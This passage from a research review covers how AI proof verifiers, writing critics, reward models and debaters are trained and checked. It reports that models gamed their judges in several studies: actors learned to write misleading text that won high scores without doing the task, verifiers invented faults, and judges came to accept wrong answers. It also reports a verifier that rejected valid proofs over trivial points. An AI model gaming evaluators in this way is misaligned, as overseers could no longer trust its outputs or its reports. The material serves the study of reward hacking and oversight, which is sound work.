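Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even, and the proof reads: "1 + 3 = 4, 3 + 5 = 8 and 7 + 9 = 16 are all even, so the sum is always even." The sums are right, but three examples cannot prove a general claim, so the expert gives the proof 0. If the meta-verifier follows its instructions correctly, four possible analyses earn these rewards:

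| Fault named by the verifier | Verifier's score | Score-only reward | Meta-verifier's rating | Reward with meta-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three examples do not prove the general claim | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 + 9 is not 16 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of the above | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The odd-looking rating in the last row follows the instructions, because the meta-verifier must accept an analysis that names no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors. In this case, the score term catches the mistake.

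A verifier that misses a minor error still earns part of the reward. If the expert gave the proof 0.5, a verifier that finds nothing and awards 1 earns 0.5 with or without meta-verification. Inventing a minor fault and awarding 0.5 would earn 1 under the score-only reward but 0 with meta-verification. Meta-verification therefore discourages invention but makes the verifier more lenient, because a verifier that cannot find the error does better to approve the proof than to make up a fault.

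On proofs held out from training, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed equally accurate. The verifier had evidently been able to score proofs just as well with worse analyses. Each analysis is rated 0, 0.5 or 1, so the share that lost marks for invented faults or other defects fell from between 15% and 30% to between 4% and 8%.

But the meta-verifier produced those ratings, and the verifier had been rewarded in training for raising them. A verifier that had learned to invent faults too subtly for the meta-verifier to notice would show the same improvement. Shao and colleagues do not report how experts rated the analyses before and after. The average rating could also rise if the verifier named fewer faults, but that is less likely because its score accuracy did not change, and a verifier that stopped reporting faults in bad proofs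 would also misgrade them.

A later paper, *CAPE* (Ball, 2025), adopts the same product of rewards and appears to measure accuracy more directly. It reports that verifiers invent faults 19% of the time without meta-verification and 4% with it. These figures are not usable as evidence that the reward makes critiques more accurate, because the paper omits necessary details. It does not say how many analyses the figures cover or who decided that a fault was invented. It also uses meta-verification to filter training examples, to delete doubtful faults from finished analyses, and as part of the reward, but does not say which of these uses produced the drop. If the meta-verifier deleted the doubtful faults and then counted those that remained, the rate would fall almost by definition.

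### Proof writers that assess their own work

Shao and colleagues next used the verifier to train a proof generator, the actor in this system. When they asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find errors. They therefore rewarded the self-analysis as well as the proof:

generator's reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-analysis score)

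self-analysis score = (1 − |generator's own score − verifier's score|) × meta-verification rating

The proof score comes from the verifier. If the verifier gives a proof 0, a generator that identifies the real error and gives itself 0 still earns 0.24. It earns nothing if it says the proof is correct or reports a made-up error instead. For a proof with a minor error, reporting the error earns 0.62 and rating the proof as perfect earns 0.50. A proof that the verifier scores as perfect earns at least 0.76, so the generator cannot earn more by writing a flawed proof and reporting the flaw.

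The generator can then use its own list of faults to revise the proof, stopping when it gives the proof full marks or runs out of attempts. In a much larger search with many proofs and analyses per problem, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, according to expert graders. Shao and colleagues did not train a version without meta-verification, so these results do not show how much meta-verification contributed.

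In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) at the chip company NVIDIA largely followed DeepSeek's reward design but changed the two weights to 1 and 0, which removed the reward for self-analysis. Their system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal threshold. It combined three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra model, one of which was trained on 414,890 examples, including 52,016 meta-verifications. Moshkov and colleagues did not test the effect of dropping the self-analysis reward, but their result shows that a system can reach this level without it, at least when separate verifiers check the proofs.

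Meta-verification also helped DeepSeek label new training data. As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and took experts longer to find. For each new proof, the researchers had the verifier write many analyses, then ran several meta-verifications on each analysis that reported a fault. An analysis counted as valid if most of these checks confirmed its findings. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score were valid, that score became the proof's label. If the checks confirmed no faults, the label was 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

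Writing many analyses makes it more likely that one will find a subtle error, but it also makes a false alarm more likely. If each analysis had a 10% chance of raising a false objection to a sound proof, 16 independent analyses would produce at least one false objection about 81% of the time.

NVIDIA's search accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 judgments. In an audit of 300 proofs, chosen to include many difficult ones, this rule rejected 81.3% of those that a jury of models from three other companies rated correct. Moshkov and colleagues tolerated these false rejections because they only delay the search, whereas accepting a bad proof ends it. In DeepSeek's procedure, a false objection could become a training label and train the next verifier to make the same mistake, so the objections need checking.

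In the last two rounds of training, the automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with experts in quality checks, but they give no figures.

### Comparing verifiers with experts

A stronger test compares the faults a verifier reports with those people have found. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts examine 888 model-written proofs in university-level mathematics. For each invalid proof, the experts marked the first fatal error and any smaller errors before it, and explained what was wrong. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, compares a verifier's analysis with the experts' notes. Its ratings agreed with human ratings 96.7% of the time.

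A verifier scores 1 if it finds all the relevant errors without adding any substantial false ones. It scores 0.75 if it finds the fatal error but misses smaller ones or adds a few minor false ones. It still scores 0.5 if it correctly rejects the proof but misses the fatal error or badly distorts what is wrong. A wrong verdict scores 0. The table gives results for four of the eleven models on invalid proofs. The last column divides the second figure by the first to give the average score per correct rejection.

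| Verifier | Invalid proofs rejected | Score when reasons count | Credit per correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 73.3% | 55.1 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49.0% | 39.1 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0 | 0.92 |

Across all eleven models, counting the reasons lowered the average score on invalid proofs by 12.3 points. A rejection that misses the fatal error still gets half credit, so this drop is not the share of rejections made for wrong reasons. GPT-5.5's average of 0.75 could mean that it nearly always found the fatal error but made small mistakes, or that half of its rejections missed the fatal error and the other half were perfect. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted most of the invalid proofs, but when it did reject one, its reasons were usually good.

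GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs. Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission, an equivalent formulation or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. The objections may describe something that is in the proof, but they don't affect its validity, and a proof writer that acted on them would be revising a proof that was already correct.

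The researchers then trained their own verifier, starting from the 35-billion-parameter model Intern-S2-Preview, and compared a reward for the verdict alone with one that also scored the reasons. On 94 proofs kept out of training, the starting model rejected 51.6% of the invalid ones. The verdict-only reward raised this to 67.3%, and scoring the reasons raised it to 72.1%. Both rewards also lowered the share of valid proofs the verifier accepted, from 76.1% to about 66%.

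Rewarding better reasons seems to have improved the verdicts too, which did not happen at DeepSeek. But the 4.8-point difference is fewer than five of the 94 proofs. The comparison also covers only verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the verifier named errors more accurately.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The same problem arises with models that compare ordinary chatbot answers. A generative reward model reads two answers, writes its reasons and picks one as better. Developers use its verdicts to train other models. A guess between two answers is right half the time, so a correct verdict is weak evidence of good reasoning.

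In an example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a user asked for advertisements with a limit of 100, which the human reviewers took to mean characters. OpenAI's o3-mini model preferred the same response as the reviewers, partly because that response was labeled "Under 100 Characters". The larger o3 model checked whether the advertisements met the limit. Both models gave the same verdict, but o3-mini's reasons matched none of the reviewers' four points, while o3's matched three.

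The researchers, from Alibaba's Qwen team and two universities, measured how well a model's reasons matched people's by splitting the people's written reasons into separate points and counting how many the model also made. Training a reward model only on its verdicts lowered its average match from 0.2505 to 0.2108. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 17.76% to 61.97%. The researchers suggest that the model replaces careful checking with easier cues because checking takes effort and barely changes the reward. When they multiplied the verdict reward by a score for matching human reasons, the match rose to 0.3718. Rewarding the reasons alone failed because the model's verdicts stopped following from its reasons.

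Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, measured how often a right verdict comes with the wrong reasons:

spurious correctness = right verdicts whose reasons do not match the reference reasons ÷ all right verdicts

They trained two sizes of Qwen3, rewarding either every right verdict or only right verdicts with right reasons. The table shows spurious correctness on three sets of answer pairs.

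| Model | Training | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | None | 45.8% | 24.6% | 45.2% |
| | Verdict only | 44.6% | 25.9% | 47.4% |
| | Verdict and reasons | 34.6% | 21.7% | 34.9% |
| 14 billion | None | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| | Verdict only | 46.9% | 29.0% | 45.7% |
| | Verdict and reasons | 29.2% | 14.6% | 26.9% |

Verdict-only training made the reasons clearly worse in the larger model and changed little in the smaller one. Rewarding the reasons helped both. However, Google's Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether other reasons matched them. For HelpSteer3 it combined comments from human reviewers, but for the other two sets it wrote reasons to fit the correct verdict. Gemini-3-Pro had the lowest spurious correctness of any model tested, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3, which may partly be because its reasons were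 compared with references written in its own style.

Bad reasons can matter even to developers who use only the verdicts. Lai and colleagues trained two copies of the same chatbot, one with the reward model RRM-32B and the other with Qwen3-14B. The reward models had chosen the better answer about equally often on HelpSteer3 (74.7% and 74.1%), but 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had mismatched reasons, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. The chatbot trained with RRM-32B earned steadily higher rewards while its performance on other tests collapsed, and the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving. Lai and colleagues think the chatbot trained with RRM-32B learned to exploit superficial features the reward model favored. The two reward models also differ in size and training, so this comparison alone cannot establish the cause.

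Written human reasons are expensive to collect. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ENGRICH*, had them for only 12,000 of their 60,000 training pairs. They used these to train a helper called MetaCritic, which lists the points a good critique of a given pair should cover and marks each one as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique. A wrong verdict earns 0. A right one earns 1 plus a bonus proportional to

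keypoint score = 2 × matched ÷ (2 × matched + missing + 2 × incorrect)

A critique that covers three of four points and omits the fourth scores 6 ÷ 7, or about 0.86. If it gets the fourth point wrong, it scores 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission does. But the formula counts only the listed points, so an invented fault about something else doesn't lower the score.

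The researchers called a critique unreliable if its agreement with the human critique's core arguments scored 0.5 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, 17.14% of the trained 12-billion-parameter model's right verdicts came with unreliable critiques, compared with 25.81% when the researchers removed the bonus.

These three projects measure agreement with someone else's reasons, so a model scores lower if it notices a real fault that the reviewer left out. The results show that verdict-only training can make models check less and rely on vaguer or more superficial arguments, but none of the projects counted false statements. *Judging the Justification* comes closer to DeepSeek's approach. It assesses whether reasons are valid and support the verdict, without using a reference explanation, then trains the model to prefer the better-justified of two equally correct verdicts.

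### Who checks the meta-verifier

Using a second model to check the verifier raises the question of who checks the second model. Shao and colleagues answer that reviewing a named fault is "easier than identifying issues from scratch", and that models need fewer examples to learn it. In the odd-number example, one addition disproves the claim that 7 + 9 is not 16, while finding an unknown error in a long proof may require testing every step. The meta-verifier also starts from the experts' ratings rather than from another model's.

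The argument is plausible, but the best published accuracy figure comes from an easier task. In Kong and colleagues' study, the model that agreed with human raters 96.7% of the time could refer to the experts' account of the errors. DeepSeek's meta-verifier has to determine whether a fault is real without such an account.

The argument also covers only faults that a verifier has identified. To find the others, DeepSeek relies on repeated analyses. If each analysis has a 10% chance of noticing an error, 64 independent analyses will almost certainly find it, but running more will not help if they all miss the same kind of error.

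Moshkov and colleagues found such a case in their audit. The submitted system had accepted 25 proofs, and the jury of outside models gave 23 of them full marks. One of the other two scored 0 because it relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample disproved its conclusion. All three Nemotron models had given that proof full marks in all eight of their judgments. DeepSeek's procedure would have labelled a proof like this correct, because a meta-verifier would have had no named fault to examine, and the next verifier would have trained on that wrong label.

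Using models from other companies does not always solve this. On Problems 3 and 6 of the 2026 IMO, both the Nemotron verifiers and the jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the submitted proofs too high. The official human graders gave each proof one point out of seven.

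## Writing critics rewarded when a model judge prefers the revision

An essay has no answer key, and competent readers can disagree about its faults. Researchers can still train a critic for such writing by having a model judge compare the drafts before and after revision, and rewarding the critic when the judge prefers the revision. A false critique therefore earns the reward if the revision merely looks better to the judge.

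### Essay feedback for simulated students

In *Closing the Loop*, Nair, Tan and colleagues (2024) built PROF, an early system that gave feedback on student essays. They built it from a University of Michigan assignment in which economics students wrote a letter about minimum wages and automation, read three reviews by classmates and revised their work.

The critic was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, first trained to imitate the classmates' reviews. It then wrote several sets of comments on each essay. Having real students revise in response to each set was impractical, so a model trained on the students' revisions did the revising instead. GPT-4 graded the revised essays with the course rubric. The researchers paired the comments that led to the best and worst revisions and trained the critic on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO makes the better text of a pair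 more probable relative to the worse one. They repeated this cycle three times.

The simulated students did not always follow the comments. In a hand count of ten essays, real students made an average of 4.5 changes that followed the feedback and 1.4 that went beyond it. At the most random of three settings, the simulator used in training made 3.6 changes that followed the feedback and 4.1 that did not. Both kinds of change affected how the comments were scored.

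A critic could also learn to write comments that suit only the simulator it was trained with, so Nair and colleagues tested theirs with a different simulator, based on GPT-3.5. In this test, training on the revisions barely improved the critic. Essays revised after comments from a critic that only imitated classmates averaged 79.4 out of 100. The best version trained on revisions reached 80.0 after one cycle, but after three cycles the trained versions scored between 77.8 and 79.4.

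The comments themselves changed more. Praise became rarer, and most versions pointed out more problems and proposed more solutions. A larger share of these points were also logically sound and consistent with the essay. This suggests that rewarding the result need not make feedback less accurate, but the evidence comes from one assignment and relies heavily on model evaluators.

### From preferences to a critique's utility

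*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to dialogue, summaries, question answering, mathematics and code. In its method, RCO, the actor writes five revisions for each critique. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compares each revision with the original answer twice, swapping their order the second time so that position does not decide the result. A comparison scores 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original.

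critique utility = average score of the ten comparisons

A critique whose revisions win seven comparisons, tie two and lose one has a utility of 0.8. Training then aims to change the critic's probabilities as follows:

new probability of a critique ∝ old probability × exp(utility ÷ β)

A smaller β allows bigger changes. If β were 0.5, the probability of a critique with a utility of 0.9, relative to one with a utility of 0.5, would increase by a factor of about 2.2. The formula has no term for whether the critique is true.

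For comparison, Yu and colleagues trained other critics on direct preferences, where the same judge read two critiques and chose the better one. The table gives results for critics based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4 made the comparisons in the second column, and the last three columns show how many answers were right on two mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark.

| Feedback | Utility, as judged by GPT-4 | MATH | GSM8K | MBPP |
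|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers, no revision | – | 17.1% | 42.1% | 35.8% |
| Revision without a critique | 72.6 | 22.9% | 54.4% | 37.2% |
| Untrained critic | 75.8 | 25.4% | 58.1% | 39.3% |
| Critic trained on preferred critiques | 72.9 | 21.9% | 60.8% | 39.0% |
| RCO | 84.3 | 32.3% | 71.0% | 41.1% |

GPT-4 usually preferred the revision even when the actor had read no critique, so most of a critique's measured utility comes from the actor trying again. All critiques share this benefit, so it cancels out in training, as in GRPO. RCO's advantage over the other critics is therefore more informative than its utility of 84.3.

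Accuracy, measured by answer keys and program tests rather than by the judge, rose on all three benchmarks, so the RCO critic had not simply learned to make wrong answers look better. But a critic that gives away the solution would also raise these scores.

Human evaluators compared critiques of 200 answers. They preferred RCO's critique to the untrained critic's in 48% of cases, preferred the untrained critic's in 17%, and judged the rest ties. For each preference, they chose accuracy, thoroughness, clarity or constructiveness as the main reason. Yu and colleagues conclude that RCO's critiques stood out as correct, clear and easy to act on. The critic trained on preferred critiques wrote more thorough but vaguer analyses, and occasionally made incorrect criticisms or criticised the wrong thing. An evaluator could prefer a critique for its clear suggestions even if one of its claims was false,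 so these preferences don't measure how many errors the critiques contained.

Preferred critiques did not always lead to preferred revisions. In question answering, people preferred the critiques from the critic trained on direct preferences to RCO's by 40% to 32.5%, but they preferred the revisions based on RCO's critiques by 47.5% to 37.5%. This is a reason to reward the revision, but it also means that a judge's opinion of the revision can't replace checking the critique.

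Yu and colleagues then repeated the training with other judges. The least accurate one gave the worst results, while the rest produced critics with utilities between 82 and 84. Even using the small critic itself as the judge worked about as well as using the stronger judges. RCO may work with weaker judges because the researchers collected all the critiques before training. The critic could learn which ones the judge rewarded, but it had little opportunity to try new kinds of critique that might also earn rewards.

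### Rewarding the revision, the critique or both

In August 2026, Kim and colleagues compared three rewards for critics of creative writing and research reports. The critic and actor both started as Qwen3-8B. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI. They trained each critic with GRPO, using four critiques per answer. The rewards differed in what the judge could see:

| Reward | What the judge reads | What it returns |
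|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | Request, original answer, revision | 1 if the revision is better, 0.5 if roughly equal, 0 if worse |
| Critique-only | Request, original answer, critique | Six ratings from 1 to 10, which are averaged |
| Combined (TAIScore) | Request, original answer, critique, revision | A final rating from 1 to 10 |

Under the critique-only reward, the judge rates the critique on whether it is specific, actionable, focused on the main issues, faithful to the answer, complete and constructive. Only the faithfulness rating directly penalises invented problems. A critique that scored 1 for faithfulness and 9 for everything else would still average 7.7, though a judge that detected the invented problems would probably lower the other ratings too.

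For the combined reward, the judge first rates the critique, how closely the actor followed it, whether the targeted aspect improved, and whether everything stayed true to the request. It then gives a final score, the only one used in training. Its instructions are to score low if the critique is vague or unfaithful, or if the revision improved for unrelated reasons. They set no fixed penalty for a false statement, so the judge decides how much it matters. Like Critique-RL's reward in mathematics, this one depends on both the critique and its effect, but here a model judges both.

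Suppose a story ends with its hero returning home, and the critic complains that it has no ending. The actor rewrites the last page and the story improves. The outcome-only reward is 1 because the judge isn't shown the complaint. The other two rewards should be low if the judge checks the complaint against the story. Suppose instead that the critic rightly calls for a new plot, but the actor can't write one and the revision is no better. The critique-only reward may still be high, but the other two should be low.

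Kim and colleagues compared the trained critics directly by having the same actor revise the same answers on WritingBench, a set of 1,000 writing tasks. The original answers averaged 72.33 out of 100.

| Feedback given to the actor | Score after revision | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 73.30 | +0.97 |
| Generic advice | 73.34 | +1.01 |
| TAIScore critic's critique of a different answer | 72.88 | +0.55 |
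| Untrained gpt-oss-120b critic | 73.82 | +1.49 |
| Critic trained on the critique-only reward | 74.23 | +1.90 |
| Critic trained on the outcome-only reward | 74.44 | +2.11 |
| Critic trained on the combined reward | 75.11 | +2.78 |

The combined reward gave the largest gain, and all three trained critics did better than an untrained critic many times their size. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage for combining the two kinds of reward in web design, where browser tests rather than a model judge measured the improvement.

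The comparison does not show that checking the critique caused the gain. The outcome-only judge can return only three values. If all four revisions beat the original, all four critiques earn 1, and GRPO has no difference to learn from. The combined reward has ten levels, so it can still rank them. A more finely graded outcome reward might have closed some of the 0.67-point gap, but Kim and colleagues did not test one.

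They also used the critics to train the actor, applying DPO to 6,000 pairs of original answers and preferred revisions for each critic. The actor's first attempts then scored 75.63 when trained on the outcome-only critic's pairs and 75.96 when trained on the combined critic's. Updating the critic and actor in turn over three rounds raised the score to 76.72. The choice of reward made less difference in training the actor, perhaps because the researchers kept only revisions that the judge preferred, which removed many of the critics' failures.

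### What the controls say about content

The actor gained 0.97 points by revising without a critique, about a third of its gain with the combined critic and almost half of its gain with the outcome-only critic. Generic advice to improve correctness, clarity, relevance and overall quality added almost nothing to the 0.97 points.

The third control used real critiques from the combined critic but paired each one with an answer it wasn't written for. The mismatched critiques kept the critic's usual style and level of detail, yet the actor gained less with them than with no critique. It gained 2.23 points more with matched critiques than with mismatched ones, so it used their specific content.

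But a critique can be relevant to an answer without being accurate. Advice on a love poem's imagery is useless for a business report, whereas the false complaint about the missing ending at least directs the actor to part of the right story. A critique can also contribute ideas. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the critic suggests adding a former rival to a martial arts story, and the actor does so, which may improve the story even if nothing was wrong with it before. To isolate the effect of accuracy, the researchers would have needed critiques of the right answer that kept the suggestions and changed only the diagnosis from true to false.

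In another example, an untrained critic asked for named recent studies in a report on quantum computing, and the actor added some references. Kim and colleagues note that the report's citation claims remained weakly grounded. The request was reasonable for an academic report, but the actor had no sources to consult. A judge that reads only the text may reward the added references even though it can't tell whether they support the claims.

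The researchers checked the judge against another company's model. Claude Opus 4.8 and gpt-oss-120b scored 800 revisions, four for each prompt, under the combined reward's instructions. Excluding ties, they agreed 77.9% of the time on which of two critiques deserved the higher score. The critic in this test was Qwen3-8B, apparently before training, so the result does not show whether the two judges would still agree about critiques from a model trained to score well with one of them.

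People also preferred the final answers. Three university students compared answers to 50 prompts, and a majority preferred the answer from the actor trained with the combined critic on 42 prompts and the original actor's answer on 3, with 5 ties. This is good evidence that the improvement was not limited to the model judge's preferences. But the students did not compare the combined reward with the outcome-only or critique-only versions, or assess the critiques.

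### Putting false points into good critiques

An experiment with video captions comes closer to providing the missing control. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators criticised captions written by a model. The model rewrote each caption, and the annotators adjusted their critique until the new caption was right. The researchers then trained an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to write captions, recognise the better of two captions and write critiques.

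They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write flawed versions of the critiques in the training data. To make a critique inaccurate, Gemini replaced a correct point with a false one. If the annotator had written that a man was wearing black, not white, Gemini might change "black" to "blue". If the caption was already right, Gemini invented a fault. In other versions, it left out a necessary correction, or kept the complaint but removed the fix.

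| Critiques used in training | Caption score | Better caption recognised | Critique score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate human critiques | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| With false points | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| With a correction missing | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| With the fix removed | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Written by Gemini without seeing the video | 10.9 | 44.5% | 21.1 |

The caption and critique scores measure how many short word sequences the model's text shares with a human-approved reference. False points in the training critiques lowered the caption score by a third, and the model recognised the better caption about as often as it would by guessing. The critique score also fell, which is less surprising because the model was learning to imitate false critiques.

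False points did more damage than missing corrections or missing fixes, though the three changes may have altered different amounts of each critique. The experiment is direct evidence that the accuracy of critiques can matter a great deal for a model that learns from them.

However, the false points contained false instructions, so an actor that followed one and changed the man's shirt to blue would make the caption wrong. The false diagnosis in the substring problem, discussed in the earlier section on code, came with advice that would still have produced a correct program. A false complaint about a story can likewise prompt a good rewrite. Cen and colleagues also trained on a fixed set of critiques and did not reward a critic for its effects, so their result shows that false critiques can be harmful, but not whether an outcome reward would make a critic write more of them. Even a reward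 based on the revised caption could discourage the error about the shirt if the judge watched the video, but a judge of an essay often has nothing comparable to check.

### Actors that learn to please the judge

How much a reward based on a judge's opinion can be trusted depends on what happens when a model trains against it for a long time. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with actors trained directly on a judge's scores. The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, which also supplied all the rewards in the TAIScore study. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores, which ranged from 0 to 9. Some of these small judges scored an answer immediately, and others reasoned about it first. The researchers then trained actors to earn high scores from the small judges and checked the results with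 the reference judge.

Actors trained with the non-reasoning judges eventually received close to the maximum score from them, but their scores from the reference judge fell. Larger judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed this, and a KL penalty did not prevent it.

With the reasoning judges, scores from both judges rose. But when Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers from one actor, based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had learned to consistently write text that misled the judge instead of doing what the user had asked. Several changes to the reference judge's instructions failed to stop it.

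The same actor also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different prompts and a different judge, GPT-4.1. In creative writing it scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The actors based on the other two models did not score as well, so the result depends on the actor as well as the judge. But it weakens the case for relying on agreement between judges from different companies, since these two judges favored the same answers because the same tricks worked on both.

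A critic trained on the outcome-only reward can succeed this way only indirectly. The judge never reads its critique, so the critic would have to get the actor to write the misleading text. The combined reward lets the judge check the critique, but also lets the critic's own words influence the judge. Neither Liu and colleagues nor the TAIScore study tested which effect is stronger.

The amount of training may also matter. Liu and colleagues saw scores from the reference judge rise sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps with a batch size of 1,024, while the TAIScore critics trained on only 6,000 prompts in batches of eight. The students also strongly preferred the resulting actor's answers, which makes wholesale manipulation unlikely in that case, but a good result from a short run is weak evidence about a longer one.

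### A hidden answer key

Subtler errors can appear much sooner. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on math problems with a judge's opinion as the reward and kept an answer key hidden from both the models and the judge. Qwen3-4B answered each GSM8K question several times and judged its own answers. DPO then made the accepted answers more probable than the rejected ones. Training took only two rounds of 128 questions each.

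The judge's pass rate on the test questions rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. Out of 100 answers, the judge now accepted 94, although only 20 were right. It must therefore have accepted at least 74 of the 80 wrong ones. Zhou writes the relationship as

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of right answers rejected

The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's written reasoning. When the model could reason at length, it got 76% to 88% of the answers right, and the gap shrank to between 0.09 and 0.13. The danger is greatest when the model makes many mistakes that the judge could accept.

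In a control, Zhou rewarded answers that matched the key. The gap did not grow, which suggests that relying on the judge's opinion caused the earlier growth. Even with this perfect reward, accuracy rose by only 0.03 in this setting. RCO may have turned out better partly because its actors could correct many of their mistakes after reading a good critique, so the critic could often satisfy the judge by leading them to a right answer. If the actor cannot produce a better answer, a more convincing wrong one may be the only way to raise the score.

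Other judges also accepted more wrong answers after training. Qwen3-14B accepted 57% of them before training and 77% afterwards. In one run, a panel of models from three companies, which had to approve an answer unanimously, still passed 55% of the wrong ones, up from 44%. Using the panel's approval as the reward raised the rate to 73% by the end of training, because the actor learned to satisfy all three models at once. But when Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both actor and judge, the pass rate rose in only three of five runs.

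The judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when it was told to recompute the solution before deciding. It accepted 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the actor's, which it could still see. Zhou also tried a stricter version as the training reward, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the actor's answer and accepted that answer only if it matched its own. This version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

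This works only if the judge can solve the problem. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these questions when it could reason. On programming problems, writing a solution first helped a judge with 8 billion parameters but made one with 1.7 billion slightly worse, because most of the smaller judge's solutions were wrong.

It is harder to see how the method would apply to an essay, because two good essays need not match, so the judge cannot write its own and reject everything different. Zhou suggests that a judge might commit to a list of criteria in advance, but leaves this to future work. Liu and colleagues had already tried something similar. They had the reference judge write criteria for each request, then gave those criteria to a non-reasoning judge, both when training it and when using it to train actors. The criteria raised that judge's agreement with the reference judge from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale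 where 100 is perfect, but the actors still learned to score well with it while scoring badly with the reference judge. Zhou also mentions debate, in which a second model has an incentive to point out errors that a lone judge would accept.

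## Debate critics trained to win over a weaker model judge

A critic in a debate addresses the judge directly, so it can earn its reward without an actor revising anything. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which predates all the experiments described so far, proposed training models this way so that people could supervise systems that know more than they do. Two models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which model gave the most true and useful information. One model's win is the other's loss. After training, developers need only the opening answers, because the argument's purpose was to supply a reward.

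The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". One of the paper's examples shows how refutation could work even when the judge can't check the original claim. Suppose a debater claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them, but the opponent can ask the debater for the count in each half of the range. The two counts must add up to the total, so if the total is false, at least one of the counts must be too. The opponent picks a half with a false count and asks again. After about twenty rounds, they are arguing over whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

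Irving and colleagues also proved a general version of this. With perfect debaters, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a single answer without a debate can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. The proof assumes that the judge makes no mistake at the last step. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that it takes experiments to find out whether the wager holds for real judges and questions.

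"AI Safety via Debate" reported a small test with handwritten digits. A classifier that saw six random pixels of a digit identified it correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters chose the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the classifier picked the true digit 88.9% of the time. However, the debaters could mislead the classifier only through their choice of pixels, because they couldn't lie about what a pixel showed.

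The original design also gave neither debater a reason to start by defending a falsehood. Both could give the same answer, and the judge could penalize a misleading statement once the opponent exposed it. Later experiments mostly dropped this feature.

### Debating a story that the judge cannot read

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters to debate questions about short stories. They assigned one debater the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. Both debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts, and each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in its side. At each turn the researchers sampled two speeches, played the debate out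 from each, and used DPO to favor the speech that led to the higher reward.

The trained debater beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates. The judge's accuracy also rose by 4 percentage points, even though half the debaters had been learning to defend wrong answers. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not improve accuracy.

After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while the lone persuaders quoted 70% fewer, though that drop was barely significant. The debaters' win rates with the judge they had trained on had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with GPT-4o, which had played no part in training. For the lone persuaders, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned what worked on one particular judge.

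However, there was little sign that debaters refuted lies. Averaged over training, the judge was right in 77% of debates. It did almost as well (75%) when it read speeches for both sides by lone persuaders, who never saw each other's arguments. It was also as accurate in debates with a single round, which left no chance to reply, as in those with two. The judge seems to have benefited from seeing evidence for both answers, which the debaters had to take from a text they couldn't alter.

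### Harsher critics and more accurate actors

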